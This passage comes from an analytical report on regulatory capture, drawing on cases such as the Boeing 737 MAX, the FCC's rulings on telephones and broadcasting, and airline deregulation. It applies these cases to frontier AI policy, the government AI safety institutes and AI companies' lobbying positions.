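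The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed about AI policy disagreed about how much the revolving door matters. Several described it as common in Congress, where AI companies had hired lobbying firms with former technology staff. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had gone to Microsoft. In France, Cédric O, a former digital minister once known as a critic of the technology industry, joined the AI developer Mistral and pressed for a looser EU AI Act. Other interviewees did not think the revolving door was a major problem yet, but expected it to grow once there were detailed rules to interpret. Companies also help fund positions for technical experts in government. These experts can prevent badly designed rules, but one interviewee thought they also make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely.

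### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Investigators soon wanted to know why the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved MCAS.

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft, so it authorises some of the manufacturers' own employees to check designs on its behalf. Until 2009 the FAA appointed these employees at Boeing, and they dealt directly with FAA engineers. After that, Boeing ran a unit that selected and managed them. The unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 people supervised it.

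The FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing early in the process and 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. Meanwhile, Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS to judge whether Boeing's assessment was adequate.

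Democratic staff of the House transportation committee published the fullest inquiry in September 2020. They found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and called the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training airlines would have to provide.

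In much of this account, a company hid information from its regulator, whereas in Laffont and Tirole's model the regulator hides information from Congress. But the House inquiry also found cases in which FAA managers knew about a danger and overruled their own specialists. More than half a dozen specialists had objected that debris from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cables. Their managers accepted Boeing's view that changing the design would be impractical.

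Congress shared the responsibility. It had encouraged delegation for years, and a law that President Trump signed on 5 October 2018, just over three weeks before the first crash, pushed the FAA to delegate still more. Delegation had also coincided with a strong safety record, which gave people some reason to think the system worked. From early 2009 until the first MAX crash, only one passenger died in an accident on a scheduled flight by a large American airline.

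In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, but it gives the agency a say in who does the work and requires it to provide advisers whom those employees can consult. Managers who interfere with the employees can face fines. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about systems that could make an aircraft dangerous, and the agency must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certification of the most critical new features.

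The law also created a panel of outside experts, which reported on Boeing in February 2024. The panel found that the company had made interference harder by reorganising the unit. But Boeing still decided the pay of the unit's members, and the panel warned that managers could use this to retaliate against them.

### What experts and news reports reveal about AI

Wei and colleagues carried out their 17 interviews in January and February 2024. They spoke to congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States, and did not approach anyone working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a list of ways in which companies can influence policy and said which mattered most for AI.

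In fifteen of the interviews, people identified agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider. Interviewees said companies warn of losing a race with China, or treat safety and innovation as opposites. Some thought companies use their own voluntary safety policies to set the terms for later laws. One complained that the attention paid to chatbots and image generators distracts from police and military use of AI. Another said companies like to argue about technical details because they know more about them, which leaves many other groups unable to take part.

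Interviewees mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying and private dinners, in thirteen interviews. In ten, they mentioned academic capture, in which companies influence researchers who in turn influence officials. Companies can offer money, computing power or prestigious positions to academics who already agree with them, so they don't have to pay anyone to change their mind. In nine, interviewees mentioned companies' control of information, including OpenAI's decision to reveal less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. Information overload came up in only one interview, in connection with comments on a federal guide to managing AI risks.

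Status came up in seven interviews as a source of influence. Elected officials like to be seen with a famous chief executive, and some executives dismiss outside critics as people who have never built anything. But no interviewee thought officials identified with the AI industry the way Kwak says bank regulators identified with bankers.

Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hold back competitors, and one of them thought such barriers hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. Most did not believe companies had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI.

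Interviews are a good way to learn about private meetings that leave no public record, but they cannot establish how common a practice is. Wei and colleagues did not choose their 17 interviewees at random, so agreement among 15 of them does not mean that 88 percent of all experts would agree. Showing people a list may also have prompted some answers. The interviews took place before there were any American laws on frontier AI to enforce, so the interviewees could only guess how companies would treat the officials who enforced them.

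Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms of capture" and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from the researchers' own collection, and the other 75 were Reuters articles from around the time of the negotiations over the EU AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances, with at least one in every article except 11 from Reuters. The most common types were attempts to influence public debate and disregard for existing laws. The most frequent argument against regulation was that it stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles.

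The total of 249 instances is weak evidence of how much capture there is, because 79 of them came from 25 articles that the researchers had collected themselves and that were meant to be about capture. Lobbying appeared in 10 of those articles but only about 2 of the 75 from Reuters. Choosing the categories also took a lot of judgement. Two people read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion and dropped the cases on which they could not agree.

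Birhane and colleagues also use "capture" much more broadly than Wei and colleagues do, including hyping technology, complaining of unfair rules and breaking copyright or privacy law. But a company that breaks a law has not necessarily influenced the people who write it. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not measure the extent of capture or show that any of these practices changed policy. They still call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which goes well beyond what a count of news stories can support.

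The list is more useful as a guide to where to look, but one method of looking is not enough. Lobbying and other advocacy came up in 13 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, but lobbying was almost absent from the Reuters articles in the other study. Reporters seldom learn what happened in a meeting, so someone who relied on the news would miss much of the influence that insiders consider most important.

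### Government testers and the companies they test

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their staff test leading models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

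The British and American AI safety institutes started without legal power to demand access to models, so companies decided what the testers could see and when. In April 2024 Politico reported that several leading developers had not yet given the British institute access to their models before release, despite a promise made at the AI safety summit the previous autumn. The American institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that August. The two institutes then jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and warned in both reports that they had limited time for testing.

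In Laffont and Tirole's model, an agency's chance of discovering the truth depends on its budget. For these testers, it has also depended on the time and access the company gives them. They are less likely to find anything with two days and an ordinary user account than with a month and a version without safeguards. Testers who want to see a developer's next model also have a reason to be tactful about the current one. Private evaluators placed inside AI companies have the same incentive. It is unclear whether this has ever changed a published result.

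The institutes have also recruited from the companies. Paul Christiano, the American institute's first head of AI safety, used to run a research team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It would be hard to test frontier models without such people. One person interviewed by Wei and colleagues compared AI to nuclear power in the 1950s, because most leading experts have ties to the industry or would look for a job in it after leaving government. The studies of patent examiners and securities lawyers suggest that the prospect of an industry job could make testers either more lenient or more thorough.

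The institutes depend less on companies for their methods. The British government provided £100 million for the team that became its institute, which later wrote its own testing software, Inspect, and let anyone use it. In 2025 the American testers found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within a day. Government staff can thus find problems that a developer has missed, although OpenAI had good reason to want to know about this kind of problem.

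The EU AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and to fine a developer that refuses. The Commission still needs people who know how to test the model, and the act lets it appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

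## Telephones, broadcasting and airlines: regulators that kept rivals out

For much of the twentieth century, American agencies decided who could connect a device to the telephone network, broadcast on a frequency or run an airline between states. Congress told these agencies to serve the public interest, but they also protected established companies from competition, sometimes for decades. The evidence that the companies caused this is much stronger in some cases than in others.

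### The ban on attaching things to a telephone

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system until 1984. Its terms of service, which it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), forbade customers to attach any device that the telephone company had not supplied. AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the network if people connected whatever they liked to it. The ban also protected AT&T's equipment business from competitors.

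The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped on to a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its maker had been selling it since 1921, and customers had used more than 125,000 of them. AT&T warned dealers and customers that the cup broke its rules, and some distributors stopped selling it. The maker complained to the FCC in December 1948. The FCC issued a preliminary decision in AT&T's favour in 1951, heard objections that November, and took another four years to reach essentially the same decision. It accepted that the cup did not damage the network but found that it could make the speaker's voice quieter and less clear.

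The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overruled the FCC in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle v. United States of America* (1956). The judges pointed out that a customer could muffle a call just as well by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, and that muffling affected only the two people talking. They also noted that AT&T could sell its own devices until the FCC told it to stop, while a competitor had to wait for permission. Delay therefore helped AT&T whatever the FCC eventually decided.

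The FCC then told AT&T to allow harmless devices. AT&T filed new terms that still banned equipment linking its network to other systems, and the FCC let them take effect. The ban covered the Carterfone, a device that connected a telephone call to a two-way radio. Its maker, Thomas Carter, produced about 4,500 of them between 1959 and 1966, and sued AT&T under antitrust law. The court referred the dispute to the FCC, which struck down the ban in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968). AT&T had said it needed absolute control over every part of the system. The FCC replied that nobody expects a single company to supply all the parts of a space probe. AT&T could still set reasonable technical standards and exclude devices that caused harm.

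AT&T responded by requiring a protective device between its network and other companies' equipment. Firms that wanted to sell modems spent years fighting for unobstructed access, according to History of Computer Communications' *AT&T and Computer Inquiry I 1969*. From 1975, the FCC replaced this requirement with a registration scheme that let any manufacturer connect equipment that met published standards.

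The FCC's treatment of Hush-A-Phone looks like capture, but it could also reflect dependence on AT&T's expertise. History of Computer Communications reports that in early 1968 the FCC's telephone staff had to hire outside consultants because they could not analyse the comments they had received on computers and communications. A few months later the same staff recommended ending the ban, and the commissioners agreed unanimously.

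### The long wait for mobile phones

*Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications* (Hausman, 1997) reports that mobile phone technology was ready by the early 1970s, but Americans could not buy the service until late 1983, when it was already available in Japan and Scandinavia. AT&T, which had invented the technology, wanted to be the only provider in each city, arguing that one large network would make better use of scarce radio frequencies. Potential competitors wanted the FCC to exclude AT&T because mobile phones might one day compete with its local telephone monopoly. The FCC changed its mind more than once before settling on two licences per city, one for the local telephone company.

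Hausman estimated the cost from consumer surplus, the difference between what a service is worth to customers and what they pay for it. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, then:

consumer surplus = total spending / (2 × elasticity)

Hausman used data from the 30 largest cities to estimate that demand for mobile service fell by 0.51 percent when the price rose by 1 percent, an elasticity of 0.51. Americans were spending about $24 billion a year on mobile service by 1996. With a straight demand line, that elasticity puts their consumer surplus at about $24 billion a year too. Hausman thought this estimate was too low, and got about $50 billion with a curved demand line.

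He estimated the loss in 1983 by assuming that Americans would already have had mobile phones for ten years, but at prices 50 percent higher than in 1994. This gave a loss of $33.5 billion, or $16.7 billion if demand was also half as great. He put the cost of the whole delay at close to $100 billion.

The economist Ariel Pakes criticised Hausman's statistical methods in a published reply, but thought the lower estimates were essentially right. Gregory Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, raised a more serious problem. Handsets cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991, so Hausman's assumption about early prices may have been far too optimistic. Rosston also noted that the FCC's decisions in 1974 and 1975 would have given each city a single operator. Without the delay, Americans might have had mobile phones sooner, but from a monopoly rather than two competing companies. The cost of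 the delay was therefore probably well below $100 billion, though still large.

Hausman thinks the FCC delayed because it wanted to avoid a very difficult decision. The delay did not simply protect an incumbent, since AT&T had to wait years to sell its own invention. As with slow drug approvals, the people who lost most could not easily see what they were missing.

The FCC also kept telephone companies out of a new market. In 1981 AT&T asked to offer voicemail as part of its ordinary telephone service. The FCC refused, partly because it feared AT&T would make telephone customers pay for the new business. A court order breaking up AT&T then kept its former local companies out until 1988. Hausman estimated that a year without voicemail cost customers at least $1 billion. Rosston suggested that the FCC may have used permission to offer voicemail as a bargaining tool to make AT&T open its network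 to competitors.

### FM radio and cable television

FM radio, which Edwin Armstrong patented in 1933, had much less static than AM. By the end of the Second World War, about 50 FM stations were broadcasting to roughly 400,000 receivers, on frequencies between 42 and 50 megahertz. In June 1945 the FCC moved FM to a higher band, now 88 to 108 megahertz, which made all of those receivers obsolete. It acted on a forecast that sunspots would cause interference between distant stations in the old band. Armstrong and other engineers disputed the forecast. The FCC assigned much of the old band to television, even though television is more sensitive to interference.

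Thomas Hazlett, a former chief economist of the FCC, describes the agency's treatment of FM radio as the protection of incumbents in *The Political Spectrum* (2017). FM threatened the owners of AM stations. It also competed for frequencies with television, in which RCA, the owner of the NBC network, had invested heavily. The FCC adopted a proposal from CBS, another AM network, that limited the area many FM stations could cover. FM did not draw a larger audience than AM until the late 1970s.

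Historians such as Hugh Slotten have given more weight to the engineering dispute. Signals in the old band do sometimes travel thousands of miles when there are many sunspots, and the new band had room for more than twice as many channels. FM's slow growth also has other explanations. Americans were spending their money on televisions, and many companies that owned both AM and FM stations broadcast the same programmes on both, so listeners had little reason to buy a new receiver. The incumbents had a motive and they lobbied, but it is unclear whether the FCC would have decided differently if they hadn't.

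The case against the FCC is stronger for cable television. Cable companies first served towns with poor reception, then began importing stations from distant cities. In 1966 the FCC barred them from importing distant stations into the 100 largest markets unless they showed at a hearing that it would serve the public interest. The FCC worried that cable would take viewers and advertising from local stations, and that people who could not get cable would lose their free service. The rule protected local broadcasters from competition and left viewers in large cities with fewer channels.

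The FCC loosened these rules in 1972 but continued to limit the films and sports that pay channels could show. A federal court struck down those limits in 1977. In 1980 the FCC repealed its remaining restrictions on distant stations, after its own research suggested that they did little to keep local stations in business. Fewer than one in ten American households had cable in 1970, but more than half did by 1990. Part of this growth came from satellites, which from 1975 carried channels such as HBO to cable systems across the country.

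Broadcasters had a legitimate complaint that they paid for their programmes while cable companies retransmitted them for nothing. The Supreme Court ruled in 1968 and 1974 that this retransmission did not violate copyright. Congress could have solved the problem by making cable companies pay, as it did in 1976, without restricting what viewers could watch.

Hazlett also argues that large broadcasters and politicians created radio licensing in 1927 for their own benefit. David Moss and Jonathan Lackow re-examined this claim in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the book in which Carpenter and Moss set out their test, and concluded that the historical evidence was weak. Hazlett's account of cable is more convincing because the FCC openly treated harm to broadcasters as a reason to restrict their competitors.

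### No room for another airline

Airlines struggled during the Great Depression, and Congress worried that "destructive competition" would ruin an industry the country might need in wartime. In 1938 it created the agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board, with power over fares and routes. Levine, a former attorney at the Board, writes in *Does Airline Regulation Benefit the Consumer?* (1976) that the airlines had lobbied for such a law and that a lawyer for their trade association drafted it.

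The Board let existing airlines keep their routes but never admitted a new "trunk" airline, the kind that flew the main long-distance routes. The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation* counts 79 applications from would-be entrants after 1950. Mergers reduced the original 16 trunk airlines to 11 by the late 1970s, even though traffic had grown more than a hundredfold.

In 1966 World Airways asked to fly passengers from coast to coast for $79. Levine and an airline economist calculated that the plan would earn a return of 30 to 40 percent on the company's investment. The Board gave the application low priority and, after three years without a hearing, dismissed it under a rule that unheard applications expired after that time. World Airways later tried again at $89, when the normal fare was $174.

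Existing airlines also needed permission to compete with each other. A trunk airline that wanted to enter another's route had to show that it would not harm the airline already there, as Borenstein and Rose (2014) explain in *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* In 1958, one airline carried at least 90 percent of passengers on 23 of the 100 largest routes, and two airlines together did so on another 57. The Board often gave profitable new routes to airlines in financial trouble. It frequently did not try to find out which airline could serve a route at the lowest cost, according to two of its economists, Kaplan and Graham, in *Airline Deregulation*.

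### What flights cost inside California and Texas

The Board had no authority over airlines that flew only within one state, so economists could compare regulated fares with largely unregulated ones. In 1959 Pacific Southwest Airlines (PSA) introduced a new aircraft between Los Angeles and San Francisco at a fare of $12.99. Two larger airlines were charging $18.10 to $30.31 on the same route, according to the California Public Utilities Commission (1973). By 1962 PSA had more than half the passengers, and its competitors had begun to cut their fares.

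Levine collected these examples:

| Date | Fare within one state | Fare set by the Board |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | $11.43, Los Angeles to San Francisco | $24.65, Boston to Washington, 59 miles farther |
| 1976 | $22.50, Los Angeles to San Francisco | $44, same route, for passengers from outside California |
| 1976 | $25 in working hours or $15 at other times, Dallas to San Antonio | $37, same route |

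A few busy routes in two states might not be typical, so the economist Theodore Keeler built a model of airline costs that predicted PSA-style fares to within about 3 percent. When he applied it to interstate routes, he found that fares in 1968 were 20 to almost 100 percent above the cost of an efficient service. The government's auditors reviewed and extended his work in GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States* (1977). They estimated that fares had been 22 to 52 percent too high between 1969 and 1974, which cost passengers $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year. Part of this money paid for conveniences that passengers would have lost under competition, such as frequent flights and empty seats.

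High fares did not make the airlines especially profitable, because airlines that could not compete on price competed by adding flights. Suppose a flight with 100 seats costs $6,000 to run, however many people are on board. If 71 passengers fly, the airline breaks even at a fare of about $85. If airlines add so many flights that each carries only 50 passengers, the break-even fare rises to $120. Passengers then pay 42 percent more, but the airlines make no more profit.

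Jordan (1975) found in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* that California's airlines filled about 71 percent of their seats, compared with 59 percent in the coach cabins of the trunk airlines. PSA's employees produced about twice as much as those of the trunk airlines, after rough allowances for differences in service. Aircraft makers gained from the airlines' demand for new planes, and pilots won higher pay. The airlines thus wasted much of the rent that regulation created, as the licence-seekers did in Krueger's study.

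### Airlines after 1978

Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings in 1975 that drew attention to the high fares. The Board's chairman, John Robson, began to allow more discounts in 1976. His successor, the economist Alfred Kahn, went much further, and Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in October 1978. The act phased out control of routes and fares by 1983 and required the Board to close soon afterwards.

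By 1984, 47 new airlines had entered the industry, but many did not last. From 1984 to 1987, 48 airlines failed or merged. Low-cost airlines nevertheless expanded over the following decades, and fares were considerably lower on the routes they served.

The effect on average fares is harder to measure. After inflation, the price per mile fell 2.0 percent a year in the decade after deregulation, about the same as the 2.1 percent a year in the decade before. Borenstein and Rose therefore compared actual fares in 2011 with the Board's old fare formula, which the government still updates for changes in costs. Actual fares were 26 percent lower than the formula's, a gain to passengers of about $31 billion that year.

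That figure is uncertain because the formula assumes that planes fly 55 percent full, but airlines filled 83 percent of their seats in 2011. Borenstein and Rose calculate that the whole gain disappears if regulated airlines would have filled their planes just as well. But regulation had encouraged airlines to fly half-empty planes, so a large part of the improvement probably came from deregulation. The gains were also uneven. Nearly a third of economy passengers in 2011 paid more than the formula fare, and prices were higher at airports where one airline dominated.

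### Did the railways want a regulator?

The Interstate Commerce Commission, created in 1887 to regulate railways, became the standard example of an agency that served its industry. In *Railroads and Regulation* (1965), the historian Gabriel Kolko argued that the railways had wanted federal regulation all along. Their agreements to end price wars by dividing traffic kept collapsing because members cheated, and a federal agency might provide the enforcement they lacked.

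The law's ban on agreements to divide traffic counts against this argument. Merchants and farmers had also campaigned for regulation, especially those who paid more to ship goods a short distance than others paid for a long one. Edward Purcell showed in 1967 that businessmen had supported or opposed the law according to their own circumstances, with no single group in control. Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that the commission later harmed the railways by refusing rate increases they needed for investment.

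Kolko's theory fits the later period better. In 1920 Congress let the commission approve traffic-sharing agreements and set minimum rates, and in 1935 it gave the commission power over trucking, the railways' main new competitor. An agency can therefore begin as a compromise between opposing groups, frustrate the industry for years, and later protect it.

### How deregulation won

The deregulation of the late 1970s is surprising if organised industries usually get their way, because most airlines and trucking companies opposed it, as did their unions. In a 1977 debate in the magazine *Regulation*, the president of American Airlines complained that the airline bill was really "re-regulation" and would require a larger staff at the Board. Levine thought reform would probably fail because airlines, aircraft makers, regulators and members of Congress all benefited from the existing system, but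 Congress passed it two years later.

Derthick and Quirk (1985), in *The Politics of Deregulation*, studied how airlines, trucking and telecommunications lost their protection. They argued that ideas mattered more than capture theory allowed. Economists largely agreed that these rules harmed consumers, and politicians found deregulation attractive at a time of high inflation. Agency chairmen also began to admit competitors before Congress changed the law, so companies could no longer count on keeping the old system by blocking a bill. By the end of the decade, Derthick and Quirk wrote, "capture was nowhere in sight". *What caused airline deregulation* agrees that capture theory explains these events poorly.

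In 1989 Sam Peltzman, who had extended Stigler's theory of regulation, offered another explanation, that airlines had wasted so much of their protected income on extra flights that they had less to lose from competition. This may help explain why their opposition weakened and why United, the largest airline, supported reform. The explanation fits trucking less well, because regulation was still very profitable for many trucking companies when Congress opened the industry to competition in 1980.

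Kahn's career also fits poorly with Niskanen's theory, since he used his position to help close the agency he ran. But an agency head's interests can differ from the agency's. An economist could gain more prestige by ending a bad policy than by administering it for a few more years, so Kahn did not have to act against his own interests.

Deregulation shows that an agency can stop protecting an industry without the industry's consent, but that doesn't mean the earlier protection was harmless or easy to remove. Opening the airline business to new trunk carriers took four decades, and by the end the evidence from California had been available for years.

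### How frontier AI compares

The industries in these cases differed from frontier AI, and from one another, in ways that affect how much their history can teach.

| | Telephones | Broadcasting | Airlines | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government control of prices | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | No |
| Government control of entry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not under California's or New York's frontier AI laws, but a licensing law would add it |
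| Natural monopoly, where one firm can serve the market most cheaply | Plausible for local wires | No, but frequencies were scarce | No | Uncertain: training is expensive, but several firms compete |
| Main danger to third parties | Damage to the network | Interference with other stations | Crashes, which a separate agency handled | Misuse or accidents, possibly catastrophic |

The Civil Aeronautics Board could keep fares high because it controlled both prices and entry. Most proposals for regulating frontier AI would not control prices, so companies could still undercut each other. The Board also treated harm to an existing airline as a reason to keep a competitor out. An AI licensing law could forbid officials to consider harm to existing companies, but that would not stop them from delaying an application. The Board did not hear World Airways' application, so it never decided whether the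 airline's service would be safe or useful.

Safety rules were also easier to separate from limits on competition in aviation. Congress ended control of routes and fares in 1978 but left the Federal Aviation Administration in charge of safety. A new airline still needed safe aircraft and qualified pilots, but it no longer had to show that the country needed another airline. A licence to release an AI model would be harder to divide this way, because the safety decision itself would determine who could compete.

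The telephone cases suggest a partial solution. AT&T used a real concern, damage to the network, to exclude products that did no damage. The FCC eventually published technical standards and let any manufacturer that met them connect its equipment. This worked because engineers could measure a device's electrical effects. Testers cannot yet show with similar confidence that an AI model will be safe wherever people might use it, so officials would have to rely more on judgement.

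Technology also changed more slowly in the older industries. People used the same telephone or aircraft for many years, while an AI model may fall behind its competitors within months. A six-month review could therefore take up much of the time in which a newcomer's model is worth selling. If every new model had to go through that review, users would get each one six months later.

Hausman's method would count this as a loss, but it leaves out harm to people who are not customers. That omission matters little for mobile phones but could matter enormously for AI. Suppose a six-month review would cost a model's users $20 billion in lost benefits, but would halve a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model's release causes a $10 trillion disaster. The review would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, which is less than it would cost. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100, the review would prevent $50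 billion and be worth the delay. The history of telephones and airlines can help estimate the cost of waiting, but it offers no evidence about which probability is closer to the truth.

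## What AI companies have asked governments for

Large AI companies have sometimes asked for strict rules and sometimes opposed them. OpenAI and Microsoft called for licensing in 2023, several leading companies opposed California's first frontier AI bill in 2024, and OpenAI and Anthropic asked for mandatory federal rules in 2026. Critics who think the companies want to shut out competitors often cite the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, in which bootleggers support bans on Sunday alcohol sales because the bans stop legal sellers from competing with them.

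### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal agency that reviewed the cost of proposed rules. He recalls in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that he was surprised to find that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared that his agency would get rid of them.

Yandle explained this with laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws because they think people should not drink on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because their legal competitors have to close. Regulators are content too, because the laws are easy to administer. He thought industries were most successful at winning favours when the public was already worried about a problem and the proposed solution happened to benefit the industry.

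Tullock argued that politicians have to disguise favours to industry, which wastes money. The Baptists provide a free disguise, because a politician can vote for the closing law on moral grounds without mentioning the bootleggers. The two groups don't have to meet for this to work.

Groups that support a regulation for commercial reasons can also influence what kind of rule its moral supporters get. After Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, new coal-fired power stations had to install expensive equipment to remove sulphur, even if they burned low-sulphur coal from the western states. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, and producers of high-sulphur eastern coal wanted to keep their customers. A simple limit on emissions could have cleaned the air for less money, but power stations might have met it by switching to western coal.

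Yandle's theory does not address whether anyone is sincere or whether the Baptists are right. Someone who profits from a rule may also sincerely believe in it. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, announced its support for international limits on them. It stood to profit from selling substitutes. Governments agreed on limits the following year, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. DuPont's commercial interest was a good reason to check the details of the treaty, but it was not evidence that the ozone layer was safe.

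### Who the bootleggers are supposed to be

The investor Marc Andreessen applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his account, the Baptists were people who believed that AI threatened humanity, and the bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a small group of AI companies and protected them from start-ups and open-source competitors. He added that anyone paid a salary or grants to spread alarm about AI was probably a bootlegger too. Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, has warned that federal licensing would protect the companies best able to deal with regulators.

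In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency that could grant licences for AI systems and revoke them. Yandle himself responded in Reason's *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, arguing that OpenAI could gain an advantage by helping to set standards for everyone else. But he was more careful than Andreessen about motives, and wrote that Altman's appeal "may well be altruistic—who can know?"

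The R Street Institute, which favours limited government, also accepts that many safety advocates are sincere and that companies may share their concerns. But it argues that, whatever the size of the risks, the result is the same as if industry alone had lobbied for the rules. This goes too far, because a rule that prevents a catastrophe has a benefit that a rule against an imaginary danger lacks, even if both cost competitors the same.

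The institute's explanation of why companies would want such rules is more persuasive. The market is very competitive, and the institute reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. A company under this much pressure has reason to seek protection. But that establishes only a motive, and Carpenter and Moss's test for capture also requires evidence of what the company did.

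The theory applies equally well to campaigns against regulation. Some people oppose AI rules because they value open research or free speech, or fear that China will overtake the United States. Their commercial allies are companies that would have to pay to comply with the rules. Andreessen's own firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups and has invested in OpenAI.

### What the companies have said and done

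| Date and issue | For stricter rules | Against them, or for looser ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: licensing | OpenAI and Microsoft asked for licences for the most capable models. Anthropic asked for testing and audits before release. | Google preferred existing agencies to a new AI regulator. Meta's chief AI scientist warned that a few companies would end up controlling AI. Andreessen attacked licensing as a cartel. Nvidia's chief scientist told senators that uncontrollable general AI was science fiction. |
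| 2022–2025: EU AI Act | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models in 2025. | OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had lobbied to reduce the burden on developers of general-purpose systems. Meta refused to sign the code. |
| 2024: SB 1047, California's vetoed bill | Anthropic asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs. | OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. |
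| 2025: SB 53, California | Anthropic endorsed it. | OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. Andreessen Horowitz criticised it for regulating how companies develop AI. |
| 2025: RAISE Act, New York | Anthropic and OpenAI supported the final version. | A partner at Andreessen Horowitz attacked the bill. |
| 2025: federal preemption, which would override state AI laws | Anthropic opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws. | OpenAI and Google asked for federal rules to override state laws. Lobbyists for Google, Meta and Microsoft sought the ten-year ban. Andreessen Horowitz supported preemption, and Nvidia's chief executive said state-by-state rules would bring the industry to a halt. |
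| August–September 2026: calls for mandatory rules and a slowdown | OpenAI asked California and Congress for stricter rules, and proposed international standards. Anthropic called for slower progress, and the head of Google DeepMind agreed. | – |

The leading companies' requests in 2023 fit the claim that they want strict rules to block rivals. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared an AI licence to a driving licence, which a reckless driver can lose. Companies with thousands of lawyers and engineers would have found getting a licence easier than most newcomers would.

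A few days after Altman's testimony, OpenAI proposed exempting developers and open-source projects below a "significant capability threshold" from licences and audits. This would have spared most small companies, but a newcomer would still have needed a licence just as it became a serious competitor. The exemption therefore weakens the accusation of rent-seeking but does not refute it.

SB 1047 was a better test because it was a bill that might have become law. It applied only to very expensive models, which start-ups could rarely afford to train. OpenAI told the bill's sponsor in August 2024 that it would slow innovation and drive talent out of California, although the company could have welcomed it as a barrier to new rivals. Google and Meta also opposed it. OpenAI preferred that the federal government handle the matter, but Congress was not close to passing a comparable bill.

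In July 2024 Anthropic also asked legislators to weaken the bill by removing the proposed Frontier Model Division and limiting penalties to cases in which a developer's failures had caused a catastrophe or made one imminent. Legislators made many of the changes, and Anthropic then gave the bill cautious support. An incumbent that wanted a barrier to entry would have had little reason to ask for a weaker regulator.

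By May 2025 OpenAI had reversed its position on licensing. Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before companies released powerful models would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Fear of new competitors cannot easily explain the reversal, because OpenAI faced more of them than in 2023. The political situation had changed more, since the Trump administration wanted to remove rules, while its predecessor had been interested in regulating AI.

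A company that opposes SB 1047 may still want other barriers to entry. OpenAI, for example, might support a federal licence, which would mainly require paperwork and tests, but oppose a state law that exposed it to lawsuits. Economists would therefore learn more from a company's position on particular clauses than from whether it supports "regulation".

### Public statements and private lobbying

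In September 2022, OpenAI sent European officials a paper arguing that its general-purpose systems were not "high-risk" in themselves, a position that would have spared the company the strictest duties in the draft EU AI Act. *Time* obtained the paper in 2023, while Altman was travelling the world and calling for AI regulation. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, but Altman was calling for strict rules on much more powerful future models while his company sought lighter rules for the ones it was selling.

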